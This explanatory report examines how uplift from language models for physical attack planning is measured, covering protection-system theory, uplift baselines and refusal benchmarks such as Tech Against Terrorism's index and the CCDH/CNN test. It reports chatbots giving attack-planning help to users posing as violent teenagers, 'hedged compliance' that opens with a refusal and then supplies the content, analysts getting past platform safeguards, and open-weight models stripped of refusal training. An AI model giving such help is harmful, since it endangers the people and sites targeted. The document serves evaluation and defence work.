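# Whether language models help people plan attacks on physical assets, and how this is tested

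## How physical security works and where a language model could matter

Physical security protects physical assets, meaning buildings, sites, installations and other infrastructure, against people who want to enter, damage or destroy them. It uses barriers, sensors, procedures and guards. A fairly new question is whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could give useful help to someone planning an attack on these assets, since they can answer questions on almost any subject. Developers, government bodies and outside researchers have run tests to try to find out. The results are hard to interpret without some knowledge of the obstacles an attacker faces, because alarming advice may not help anyone get past them, while routine clerical help may save an attacker weeks of work.

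### Detection, delay and response

Much of the formal theory of physical security comes from the protection of nuclear sites, where engineers divide a protection system into three functions. Detection means finding out that an intrusion is under way. Delay is anything that slows the intruder, such as fences, locks, walls or distance. Response is the arrival of people who can stop the intruder.

*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2022), draft guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines detection as a process that begins when a sensor reacts and ends when somebody has assessed the cause. The probability of detection is therefore the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of assessment, so it is low even with an excellent sensor if operators habitually ignore the alarms.

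Detecting an intruder helps only if the remaining barriers will delay them for longer than the guards take to respond. Matter (2007) calls this the principle of timely detection in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a training text from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Suppose the guards need five minutes to reach a target. If a sensor at the outer edge of the site goes off while the intruder still has eight minutes of barriers to get through, the guards arrive with three minutes to spare. If the first alarm comes from the last door, with one minute of work left, the guards arrive too late, however good the sensor is. The last sensor on a route that still leaves the guards enough time is called the critical detection point.

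This gives a precise meaning to the probability of interruption, P_I: it is the chance that the system detects the intruder somewhere on the route up to and including the critical detection point. If the sensors work independently of one another, with detection probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ at the critical point, then

P_I = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Sensors beyond that point add nothing to P_I. Nor do barriers that the intruder has already passed before the first detection.

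The probability of neutralisation, P_N, is the chance that guards who interrupt intruders then gain control of them. Multiplying it by the probability of interruption, P_I, gives the effectiveness of the protection system along a route, P_E = P_I × P_N. Matter uses the lowest P_E of any route for the whole site, reasoning that a site is only as secure as the route where protection is least effective.

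The product of P_I and P_N is sound as a definition, since P_N is conditional on interruption. But Matter's slides describe the shortcut of estimating P_I with one simple model and P_N with another, then multiplying them, as "now-discredited". The course kept the shortcut for teaching because the better practice, writing out a detailed scenario and simulating it, takes too long for a classroom.

### The risk equation

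Biringer (2007), in *Security Risk Assessment*, gives the standard equation for security risk:

R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

P_A is the likelihood that someone attempts an attack. P_E is the chance that the protection works, so 1 − P_E is the chance that an attempt succeeds. C is the consequence of success, which planners may count in deaths, money or lost service. The equation suggests more precision than planners usually have. Biringer rates P_A as high, medium or low, and warns in her slides that this relative score is not a probability. The score combines the adversary's history and intent, how attractive the target is, and the adversary's capability, which covers access to the region, materials, money, technical skill, and skill in planning and organising.

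The weakest term is P_A, the likelihood of an attack. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, argues that it cannot be treated as an independent input, because attackers consider the other two terms before they decide. They want a large enough consequence and a good enough chance of success, and they compare the target with others. Norman Rasmussen, who led the American study that founded modern risk assessment for reactors, had already said in 1976 that its methods could not quantify security risk, because attacks lack the randomness that the statistics require.

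A language model that made attacks more likely to succeed would raise 1 − P_E, and it might also raise P_A by drawing in people who would otherwise have judged the attempt hopeless. Wyss lists new technology and newly available information among the changes that can alter a risk estimate overnight.

Another approach is to rate how difficult an attack would be instead of estimating how likely someone is to attempt it. *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security* (Durán, Wyss and colleagues, 2013) scores each attack scenario on several dimensions of preparation and execution, with five levels of difficulty for each. Most members of the public could meet the requirements of level 1, while those of level 5 are normally within reach only of elite forces or operations with state support. Because the scores describe what an attack requires, they don't change when a group's motives do. They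 also let us ask more precisely on which dimensions, if any, a language model could help more people meet a demanding requirement.

### The stages of an attack

*Requirements and Recommendations for a Physical Attack Characterization Framework* (McGrath, Scott and Slone, 2023) defines an attack path as the steps an adversary takes to plan, prepare for and carry out an attack. The step that directly causes the harm is called the endpoint action. Whether an attack counts as physical or cyber depends only on this step, so a physical attack may include a good deal of computer work beforehand. The paper, written at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, adapts the stages of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyber attacks, to physical attacks. The first two stages, reconnaissance and gathering resources, needed no change, but most of the stages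 from the point of entry onwards did.

That fits the intuition that a program which produces text is most useful to attackers before they reach the site. A coarser division into five stages is enough to show where the intuition holds: choice of target, reconnaissance, acquisition, planning and execution. The stages overlap, and an attacker may skip one or return to it. The constraints on an attacker differ between stages. Durán and colleagues list personnel, materiel and knowledge as the resources an attack needs, and Wyss adds the acceptance of risk and sacrifice. Neither work ties a constraint to each stage, so the following assignment is a judgement based on their lists.

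Choosing a target takes some information, though often not much, since many important sites are well known. Durán and colleagues observe that attackers either collect the resources a target requires or pick a target that suits the resources they have, so the limit at this stage may be the attackers' estimate of their own ability. In reconnaissance, the limit is information. Some of it is public but scattered, and a model could speed up the search and help an untrained reader understand the results. The rest is available only at the site or from the people who work there, and getting it takes nerve and patience.

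Acquisition is mostly a problem of obtaining material. Durán and colleagues describe the main challenge of preparation as getting people, equipment and knowledge ready without alerting the authorities, and every purchase or recruit risks attracting notice. A language model can describe material but can't supply it. Planning depends on skill in ordering tasks, matching them to people and time, and seeing what could go wrong. Because a plan is a document, planning is the most obvious place for a language model to contribute, and also the easiest place to mistake fluent prose for competence.

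Execution needs practised skill and, above all, nerve. Wyss says it is difficult partly because it involves personal danger and requires stealth, coordination and commitment from those taking part. Fear of retribution also matters. McGrath and colleagues describe a method from the research institute RAND, built for information systems, in which escaping retribution is not essential to an attack but matters so much to many attackers that denying them escape can prevent the attempt. Written advice seems unlikely to supply much of the nerve, although a convincing plan might embolden someone who was wavering.

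### How professionals look for weaknesses

Professional vulnerability assessors examine a site as an attacker would, on the defender's behalf. They usually start from a design basis threat, which describes the number of adversaries the site must withstand, their equipment and their abilities. When McGrath and colleagues interviewed government organisations and groups inside their own laboratory, nearly all named this as the starting point.

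The final version of the IAEA guidance, published in 2025, sets out the usual steps for evaluating security at nuclear sites. Assessors plan the evaluation and collect information about the facility, its targets, its threats and the rules that apply to it. They then analyse routes and scenarios, run performance tests, and compare the results with the requirements. If the site falls short, they propose changes and evaluate it again. The tools range from checklists, through map exercises and computer simulations, to force-on-force exercises, in which staff play the attackers against the real guard force.

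Most sites get a much lighter assessment. McGrath and colleagues describe a voluntary American survey in which a government adviser visits a facility, completes a long questionnaire, and gives the site a score from 0 to 100, which the owner can compare with similar facilities' scores. A shorter version for small premises, such as places of worship, takes a few hours. The scores rank sites by their protective measures and do not predict the effects of a given attack. McGrath and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen methods and concluded that most either apply to a single sector or describe defences in detail but attacks only loosely. They recommended a common catalogue of physical attack techniques, built from observed or feasible events, with at least one countermeasure for each.

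Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that it has more than 450,000 critical assets, including people, hazardous materials, information and buildings. A team with backgrounds in biology, radiological materials, system integration and tactical response sorts these assets by how serious their loss would be, and reserves the most rigorous analysis for the few at highest risk. For those few, the analysts build virtual copies of facilities and test combinations of detection, delay and response against the design basis threat. They then test the real equipment and guards to check the figures used in the analysis.

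One of the analysts used AI to write code that cleans and merges the laboratory's asset databases. He says a job that took two analysts more than eight weeks now takes one analyst a week. The analysts already had all the data for this task, but an outsider planning an attack would start without it.

Matter insists that an analyst must use detection and delay values from the site in question, because generic figures give wrong answers. He also warns that a credible scenario has to cover the adversary's whole mission, not merely how they get past one sensor or barrier. Good scenarios are scarce even among professionals, who mostly get them from experienced colleagues, and McGrath and colleagues say that producing many of them is prohibitively slow without automation. A language model can write hundreds of scenarios. Some of the tests are meant to establish whether any of these would survive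 expert scrutiny. They use a judgement of viability, which is an expert's opinion on whether a plan could work, given without carrying it out.

### Language models and their safeguards

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, which gives it broad but uneven knowledge, and then train it further to follow instructions. Many current models can also search the web, interpret images and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or help a person do, under stated conditions.

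Developers' safeguards against harmful use include training the model to decline certain requests, filtering its output, and suspending the accounts of users who break the rules. A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. Refusal training changes which requests a model answers, but it does not reliably remove the underlying knowledge.

In red teaming, people play the adversary and try to get harmful help from a model, so that the developer can find gaps in the safeguards before someone else does. The closest equivalent in physical security is the force-on-force exercise, but a red team can show that a model's safeguards failed just by getting a harmful answer, without anyone attempting a physical intrusion.

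Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machine. They can also alter it, including its tendency to refuse requests. The developer cannot see what they do with it, suspend them or withdraw the model.

### Three questions that tests can answer

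People who ask whether AI "helps" attackers often run together three questions that need different evidence.

To test whether a model is capable of helping, an evaluator might remove its safeguards and ask experts to judge the output. Whether the version available to users will help is a separate question, which depends on the safeguards and on how persistent the user is. A refusal rate partly answers it. For an open-weight model, the second question is nearly the same as the first, because a determined user can remove the safeguards.

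The last question is whether the help would change the outcome. A capable and compliant model can still make no difference if the person could have found the same information online or already had the information they needed. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the gain over what the person could have done without the model. Measuring it requires comparing what people can do with and without the model, so a list of alarming answers is not enough. Even if a model improves a plan, the effect on anyone's safety depends on the rest of the risk equation.

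How much a language model improves an attacker's chances probably depends on the site. A facility that designs its protection around the weakest route already assumes an adversary who has found that route, so better-informed attackers should change its P_E only a little. The many assets with a fence, a camera and no guards within reach lack that margin. If their safety rests partly on few people knowing how to exploit their weaknesses, or bothering to find out, then easier access to information and planning could matter there, even though it would not at a nuclear plant.

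## What counts as uplift

Uplift is the gain from having the model, so measuring it takes two numbers. For a task at which a person can succeed or fail, the simplest definition is

U = P(success with model and internet) − P(success with internet only)

Both probabilities refer to the same kind of person doing the same task with the same time and money. If people do worse with the model, perhaps because they trust a wrong answer, U is negative.

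*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas the "treatment effect" in an ordinary trial may be positive, negative or zero. Organisations also use the word differently. According to the same paper, RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves it for help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it for the change in performance from one version of a model to the next. Uplift in OpenAI's sense involves no human user, so it can't show how much a model would help an attacker.

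### Difference, ratio and other measures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 untrained people each plan a way past a site's protection, and experts judge which plans are viable. With the internet only, 2 plans are viable. With the model as well, 6 are. This increase can correctly be reported as a ratio or as a difference. The ratio looks alarming because the model has tripled the success rate, but the difference is 0.4 percentage points, and 994 people in 1,000 still fail.

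*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. When the baseline is tiny, a single extra plan can also change the ratio a lot. One more viable plan in the internet group would cut the ratio from 3 to 2, but the difference only from 0.4 to 0.3 percentage points. A small difference can matter, though, if enough people try. An extra 0.4 percentage points adds 0.04 expected successes over ten attempts and 40 over ten thousand.

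The model may also change how many people try. If it raised the number of attempts from 100 to 300 and tripled the success rate, the expected number of viable plans would rise ninefold, from 0.2 to 1.8. A study that assigns everyone the task can't detect the extra attempts, which belong to P_A, the likelihood of an attack in the risk equation. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) treats a broader base of attackers as a separate factor in how much harm a capability could do.

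U also leaves out time saved. Someone who would have succeeded anyway contributes nothing to U, even if the model cuts two months of work to a week. Whether the saving matters depends on what was holding the attacker back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing, where language models make fraudulent emails easy to write. The FBI's complaint centre nevertheless saw no notable rise in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023, and an independent count fell sharply once a provider of free domain names shut down. Writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that attackers may just be slow to adopt the tools. Similarly, someone who plans a physical attack faster doesn't get the equipment any sooner.

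Evaluators cannot let participants carry out attacks, so they often measure the quality of plans instead. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks in an Amazon-led study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each step on an 11-point scale and estimated the chance that it would succeed. The study counted uplift as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale. This rule protects against noise in the ratings, but it is poor at detecting rare successes. A tenth of the scale for an estimated probability is ten percentage points, so a tripling from 0.2% to 0.6% would fall far short.

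### The choice of baseline

The internet is only one possible baseline. If B stands for whatever help the person already has, the general form is

U = P(success with model and B) − P(success with B only)

Here are invented figures for one model, one task and one kind of user:

| Baseline B | Success with B only | Success with model and B | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 3% | 11% | 8 points |
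| Search engine | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| Open-weight model without safeguards | 11% | 12% | 1 point |
| Friend with expert knowledge | 15% | 16% | 1 point |

An evaluator could truthfully report that the same model gives substantial help or almost none, depending on the comparison group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies and found that control groups ranged from people with basic internet search to people with access to human experts.

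The right baseline depends on the attacker and the decision being made. Comparing a model with an expert friend is fair for a group that already has a specialist, but it understates what the model offers someone working alone. Comparing it with an open-weight model is useful to a developer who wants to know whether one more release changes anything today. That comparison can't show how much language models as a whole have changed an attacker's chances, because the open-weight model already gives the attacker most of that help.

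Even an "internet only" control group is now hard to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now incorporate AI and that AI generates some of the content they find. A control group may therefore read a language model's output without opening a chatbot. Measured uplift could then shrink because the control group also had some help from AI.

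### The choice of user

A complete novice may fail with or without a model, because the main obstacle is something the model doesn't help with, and a trained person may succeed with or without one. In either case, uplift is close to zero. People in between may gain the most, since they know enough to recognise a good answer but couldn't have produced it themselves.

Gupta and colleagues recruited roughly this middle band. For three of their four domains, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not hold a degree in the field. Their results therefore don't establish how much a specialist, or someone with no scientific education, would gain. For attacks on physical assets, an evaluator would need to screen for different experience, perhaps work in construction, guarding or the armed forces.

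Uplift also depends on how skilled a person is with AI. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A low result today may therefore partly reflect participants' inexperience with AI. Researchers also cannot study real attackers, so they rely on students and professionals, who have different motives and constraints.

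An organised group can divide the work, recruit a specialist and pay for what it lacks, so advice probably helps it less than faster translation or sorting of documents would. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and release the altered version, which ordinary users then download and run. Testing novices with only the original version may therefore underestimate the help they can get.

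### What different tasks can show

Evaluators' tasks test quite different kinds of help. The simplest is retrieving a public fact. If the model supplies the fact, the evaluator has measured little beyond compliance, meaning whether the model answers, since a search engine would usually have found the fact too. Evaluators could detect a gain only by comparing how long people take to find the fact with the model and with a search engine.

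*An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (Center for Internet Security, 2026) reports that analysts at the American non-profit got around the safeguards of three popular platforms in late 2025. All three platforms gave detailed information on every topic tested, including attacks on infrastructure. The analysts had no comparison group working without a model, and they judged that the information was probably accessible through ordinary research. The test is good evidence of compliance, but it does not measure uplift. That gap is also at issue in a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office.

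A model that complies with a request may still give a wrong answer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked models realistic technical questions about cyber attacks, checked the replies, and found high compliance but only moderate accuracy. On a refusal test, a wrong answer still counts as a failure of the safeguards, although it might hinder an attacker.

Combining scattered facts is a better test, because the person has to select the relevant ones and connect them. It can show uplift if a comparison group attempts the same task without the model. Without that group, readers can easily mistake expert-sounding prose for uplift. The experts recruited by Gupta and colleagues rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain, which passed the study's threshold for expert instruction in all four domains. But the model provided material uplift only in the radiological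 domain. These results came from a pre-release version. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

Advice fitted to one site is the help most relevant to physical security, where generic figures mislead. A test of such advice can show uplift only if someone who knows the site judges the result. Otherwise the evaluator learns only that the advice sounds specific, and a model can invent specific details about a place it has no information on. If the test used a fictional site with a complete set of plans, judges could check the advice against them.

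Gupta and colleagues call the gain from using a model to correct errors in an existing plan "revisionist" uplift, and the gain from planning with the model from scratch "generative" uplift. In at least one domain the two changed significantly in opposite directions, so a study of only one could mislead. Participants in the revision test planned without the model on one day and revised with it on another, but no group revised without it, so some of any improvement may have come from having a second look.

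Finally, a model may carry out steps itself as an agent, using software tools with little supervision, though the attacker would still have to do the physical steps. A successful run shows that the model is capable, but to show uplift, an evaluator also needs to know whether the user could have done the same steps without it, and how long they would have taken. Agents could enable more people to attempt a task than advice does, since the user needn't understand each step. A failed run is weak evidence of safety because, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn, it tests one arrangement of tools and an attacker might build a better one.

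### Does public information add risk?

A common objection to alarming test results is that the information was already public. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make a careful version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that an open-weight model merely duplicates an existing risk if it gives biological information that is also on Wikipedia. They cite two studies which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that access to information may not be a major barrier to such an attack. The same may be true of attacks on physical assets, which also require material, people and nerve.

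The reply is that models help mainly by combining facts, not by supplying them. Gupta and colleagues are concerned that a model could reduce the time, skill and judgement needed to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. Ten public documents may each be harmless, and most readers would not know which three matter for a given site. On this view, synthesising information and tailoring it to a site count as uplift.

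The definition of U settles part of the dispute. P(success with internet only) measures what people manage to do with public information, which may be much less than the information would allow, so uplift can be above zero even when the information is public. The uplift isn't necessarily large, though, and the results that Gupta and colleagues report only partly support their own argument, since expert-level instruction produced clearly better plans in just one of four domains. The public-information argument is a strong objection to tests of retrieval but a weak one to tests of synthesis with a proper comparison group, because the comparison already accounts for public information.

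### From uplift to marginal risk

Uplift is what a person gains from a model. Marginal risk is the extra risk to society from a model, relative to some baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that studies of marginal risk are often called uplift studies, but the two quantities can differ. In the risk equation, uplift to a given attacker raises 1 − P_E, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Marginal risk is the change in the whole product, including any change in who attempts an attack and how defenders respond.

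Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the risk that open-weight models add. For physical assets, an analyst would first name the threat, such as a lone untrained intruder at an unguarded utility site, and then establish how much risk existed without the models and which defences were already in place. The analyst would then look for evidence that the models add risk, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

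*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the existing risk from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, then estimates how much language models add. As Wyss explains, past frequencies are an unreliable guide to deliberate attacks, which makes the existing risk hard to estimate.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven existing analyses of misuse, they found six incomplete. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where tools already existed and defenders could use models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, which open models had made much easier for non-experts to produce. They concede that the framework can't be used to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and that it can't cover risks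 nobody has thought of.

Most later criticism concerns the baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the model before. Each release looks nearly harmless, but together they add ten points. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It proposes that developers state whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

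Developers have a reason to consider rivals' models, because strict safeguards may do little to reduce the total risk if a similar model is available with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found explicit or implicit references to such comparisons in the safety policies of at least six companies as of October 2025. They object that a company can seldom verify a rival's capabilities or safeguards, and that no aviation regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging an open release only against the previous one.

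A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, though it also acknowledges that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep". Evaluators could avoid much of the confusion by reporting comparisons with both the world before modern AI, to track the accumulated change in what attackers can do, and current models, to isolate the effect of one release. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations of open-weight models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

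### When guards and intruders ask the same question

Knowledge of how protection fails is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A guard and an intruder may ask the same question about how long a certain kind of fence would delay someone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes the general point that a capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky through its user's intentions and actions.

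Safeguards that rely on the wording of a request therefore have limited ability to tell an attacker's question from a guard's. Refusing all such questions would deny help to the guard as well. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same difficulty with searches for software flaws. Because these searches are often legitimate, even a developer who monitors every request may not identify the misuse. Analysts at the Center for Internet Security think it unlikely, with moderate confidence, that developers can improve safeguards significantly while keeping their models fully useful for legitimate purposes.

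Defenders can get uplift too, and the net effect depends on who can act on a model's answers. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. That assumption carries over only partly to physical assets. A guard knows the site and can inspect it openly, which an intruder can't, but a better fence takes money and builders at every site that needs one. The assumption is more plausible where a security team is already looking for weaknesses than at the many small, unstaffed assets where no defender is.

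## Refusal tests with scripted prompts

The simplest test of a model's safeguards is to send it a fixed list of plainly harmful requests, rather than questions a guard might also ask, and count how many it declines. These refusal tests need no human participants, and an evaluator can run the same list on dozens of models. Campaign groups, journalists, academics and developers use them, and many headlines about chatbots helping terrorists come from the results.

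### From prompts to a score

Evaluators first have to write the prompts. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), from the consortium MLCommons, describes 43,090 test items generated from templates. Templates produce many prompts with little effort, but the results may not resemble what an attacker would type. Evaluators can instead start from real cases and write questions like those the attackers needed answered. This takes expert knowledge and usually yields far fewer prompts.

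The evaluator then sends every prompt to every model. In a single-shot test, the model receives one question and gives one answer. This makes the test easy to repeat, but a real user whose request was refused could try again.

The basic grading scheme has three grades: refusal, partial help and full help. Answers can be hard to grade because a model may open with a stern warning and then supply everything the user asked for. A grader who reads only the first sentence will record a refusal. Experts make fewer such mistakes, but they are slow, so evaluators with thousands of answers may use another language model as the grader. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark in development that checks its AI graders against human experts.

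Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a failure. GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, describes tests by a company called Alice, which counted an answer as a failure only if experts judged it both highly unsafe and usable in practice. Counting everything short of a full refusal as a failure would give a higher total for the same answers.

Finally, the evaluator combines the grades. The simplest result is the refusal rate. Another option is to give each answer a weight w, from 0 for no help to 1 for full help, and calculate

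S = 100 × (1 − average w)

Here are two invented models that each answered 100 prompts, with partial help weighted at 0.2:

| Model | Refusals | Partial help | Full help | Refusal rate | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 0 | 14 | 86% | 86 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 86 |

A gave full help nearly three times as often as B, although refusal rates alone make A look much safer. The equal scores are no more objective, because they depend on counting five partial answers as being as bad as one full answer, and another evaluator could reasonably choose a different weight.

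### The Tech Against Terrorism index

In July 2026 the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a benchmark of 27 models, which it describes as the first built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse. Its press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), reports that the models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15% of cases they gave what the organisation calls hedged compliance, beginning with a refusal and then supplying the content anyway. A grader who read only the opening words would therefore have reported a refusal rate of 72%.

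DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32% of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Since 43% of answers were not full refusals, roughly one in ten did not fully refuse but gave the user little help.

Published counts of the prompts range from "more than 2,300" to "almost 2,500". Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism and directs the benchmark, explains in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that the figure is the total number of graded answers from all 27 models. If the researchers divided the prompts evenly, each model answered about 90. These covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has catalogued, and each request came in versions with an openly harmful purpose, a benign purpose or no stated purpose. That leaves roughly one question per model for each combination of misuse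 and purpose, so the benchmark is better evidence about models in general than about how any one model handles a given subject.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was openly harmful and 42% when it was benign, although the technical content was identical. The overall figure of a third depends on how many requests of each version the researchers included. Hadley sees the gap as a sign of a structural weakness, because developers train models both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious ones, and a model has little besides the user's word to tell them apart. That diagnosis seems right, but some people who give a benign reason are telling the truth, and a developer might want the model to answer them. The gap is a failure only where the content is too dangerous to give to anyone, and deciding that requires judging each answer.

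Refusals also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about some other kinds of weapon. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. This last result may be the most relevant to physical assets, since a program that produces text can help most with planning. But it rests on few questions, and it bears on physical security only indirectly because the benchmark is organized by type of weapon and activity, not by type of site.

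The average does not show how a popular chatbot would respond, because the sample was an unusual mix of models. Of the 27, 23 were open-weight, and two of those had been altered to remove their refusal training. These two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Without them, the share of usable answers would fall from 32% to about 27%, assuming that every model received the same number of prompts and that graders counted every compliant answer as usable.

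LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that Anthropic's Claude scored 98 out of 100 for safety, Google's Gemini 90, OpenAI's ChatGPT 86 and xAI's Grok 83. The scores are not directly comparable because the researchers tested a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer setting of the others. It is hard to say how much this helped Claude, since a more advanced model may be better at recognising a harmful request but is also likely to give a more useful answer when it does comply.

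The sample is also too small to separate models with similar scores. If the rating works like S, one fully harmful answer out of 90 lowers a model's score by 1.1 points, so about four such answers would account for the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT.

Hadley calls every figure in the benchmark a lower bound because the researchers asked each question once and did not try again after a refusal. The figures are plausibly lower bounds on what a persistent user could get out of these models. They do not show that real attackers would get usable answers to at least a third of their questions, since that share also depends on which models they use, what they ask and what reason they give.

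### Why ChatGPT scored 86 and refused 48%

The Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls at a dance class in 2024, heard a much worse figure for ChatGPT. Tech Against Terrorism had found that it refused only 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

The two figures almost certainly measure different things. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that full refusal rates in the July benchmark ranged from almost 90% for some models to below 50% for one leading product, and that the researchers separately weighted the help in each answer. A model can therefore rarely refuse and still get a good rating if most of its other answers give little help, as invented model B does.

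If the rating works like S, ChatGPT lost 14 points over the 52% of requests that it did not fully refuse, so those answers had an average weight of 14 ÷ 52, or about 0.27. On the same assumption, Claude fully refused 89% of requests and lost 2 points over the remaining 11%, an average weight of about 0.18. Claude's advantage would then come mostly from refusing more often, and only a little from giving less harmful answers when it did not fully refuse. Tech Against Terrorism may use a more complicated formula, but any rating that weights answers by severity could produce a similar gap between a model's rating and its rate of full refusal.

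OpenAI's approach to training may explain some of the low refusal rate. Brian Fishman, who heads its policy on strategic risks, mentioned "safe completions" to the inquiry, although HeadTopics' account links the phrase to the company's referrals to the police. OpenAI normally uses the term for answers that help with the harmless part of a request and leave out the dangerous part. A strict count of full refusals treats all such answers as failures. Readers can't tell from the 48% figure alone how many of ChatGPT's answers were safe completions and how many were hedged compliance.

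HeadTopics contrasts the 48% with a refusal rate of 80% in "other AI models". That comparison must cover only some of the other models or requests, because full refusals across all 27 models in the benchmark came to 57%. With only about 90 prompts, the 48% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, even if we treat the prompts as a random sample of what attackers might ask.

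### The test by CCDH and CNN

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* explains that the researchers posed as users who signalled an interest in violence, in scenarios modelled on real kinds of attack in the United States and the European Union. They used 18 scenarios and presented the users as 13-year-old boys. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports 720 answers in total, which works out at 72 from each chatbot, or four per scenario.

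Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of cases. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity helped in every case and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT helped in 61%, according to tportal's *'Sretno i sigurno pucanje!'*, a Croatian account of the Guardian's reporting. Overall, the ten chatbots helped in about three-quarters of cases and discouraged violence in 12%.

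The exceptions were Claude and Snapchat's My AI, which tportal describes as persistently refusing. That description overstates how often Claude refused. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* puts Claude's refusals at 49 out of 72, or 68%. Tech Against Terrorism found a rate of 89% some months later, but the prompts, the grading and the version of Claude all differed. Neither figure is therefore Claude's general refusal rate, and the two results don't show whether its safeguards improved in between.

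OpenAI called the study's methods flawed and misleading, and said it had since updated its model to better detect and refuse violent content. Google said the researchers had used an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and that the chatbot had responded appropriately to some of the prompts. Meta said it had acted to fix the problem. Gizmodo also had reservations about the study's limited scope and statistical rigour.

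Google's point about versions is fair and limits what can be concluded about Gemini now, but it doesn't excuse what the product did when people were using it. A more basic limitation is that the study cannot show uplift, since it had no comparison group and some of the help consisted of locations and similar public facts. Unlike a list of isolated questions, though, it does test whether a chatbot takes account of what the user has already revealed. Giving an address to most people who ask for it is harmless, but a chatbot has good reason to withhold it from a child who has just expressed interest in an attack.

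### Developers' tests and changing models

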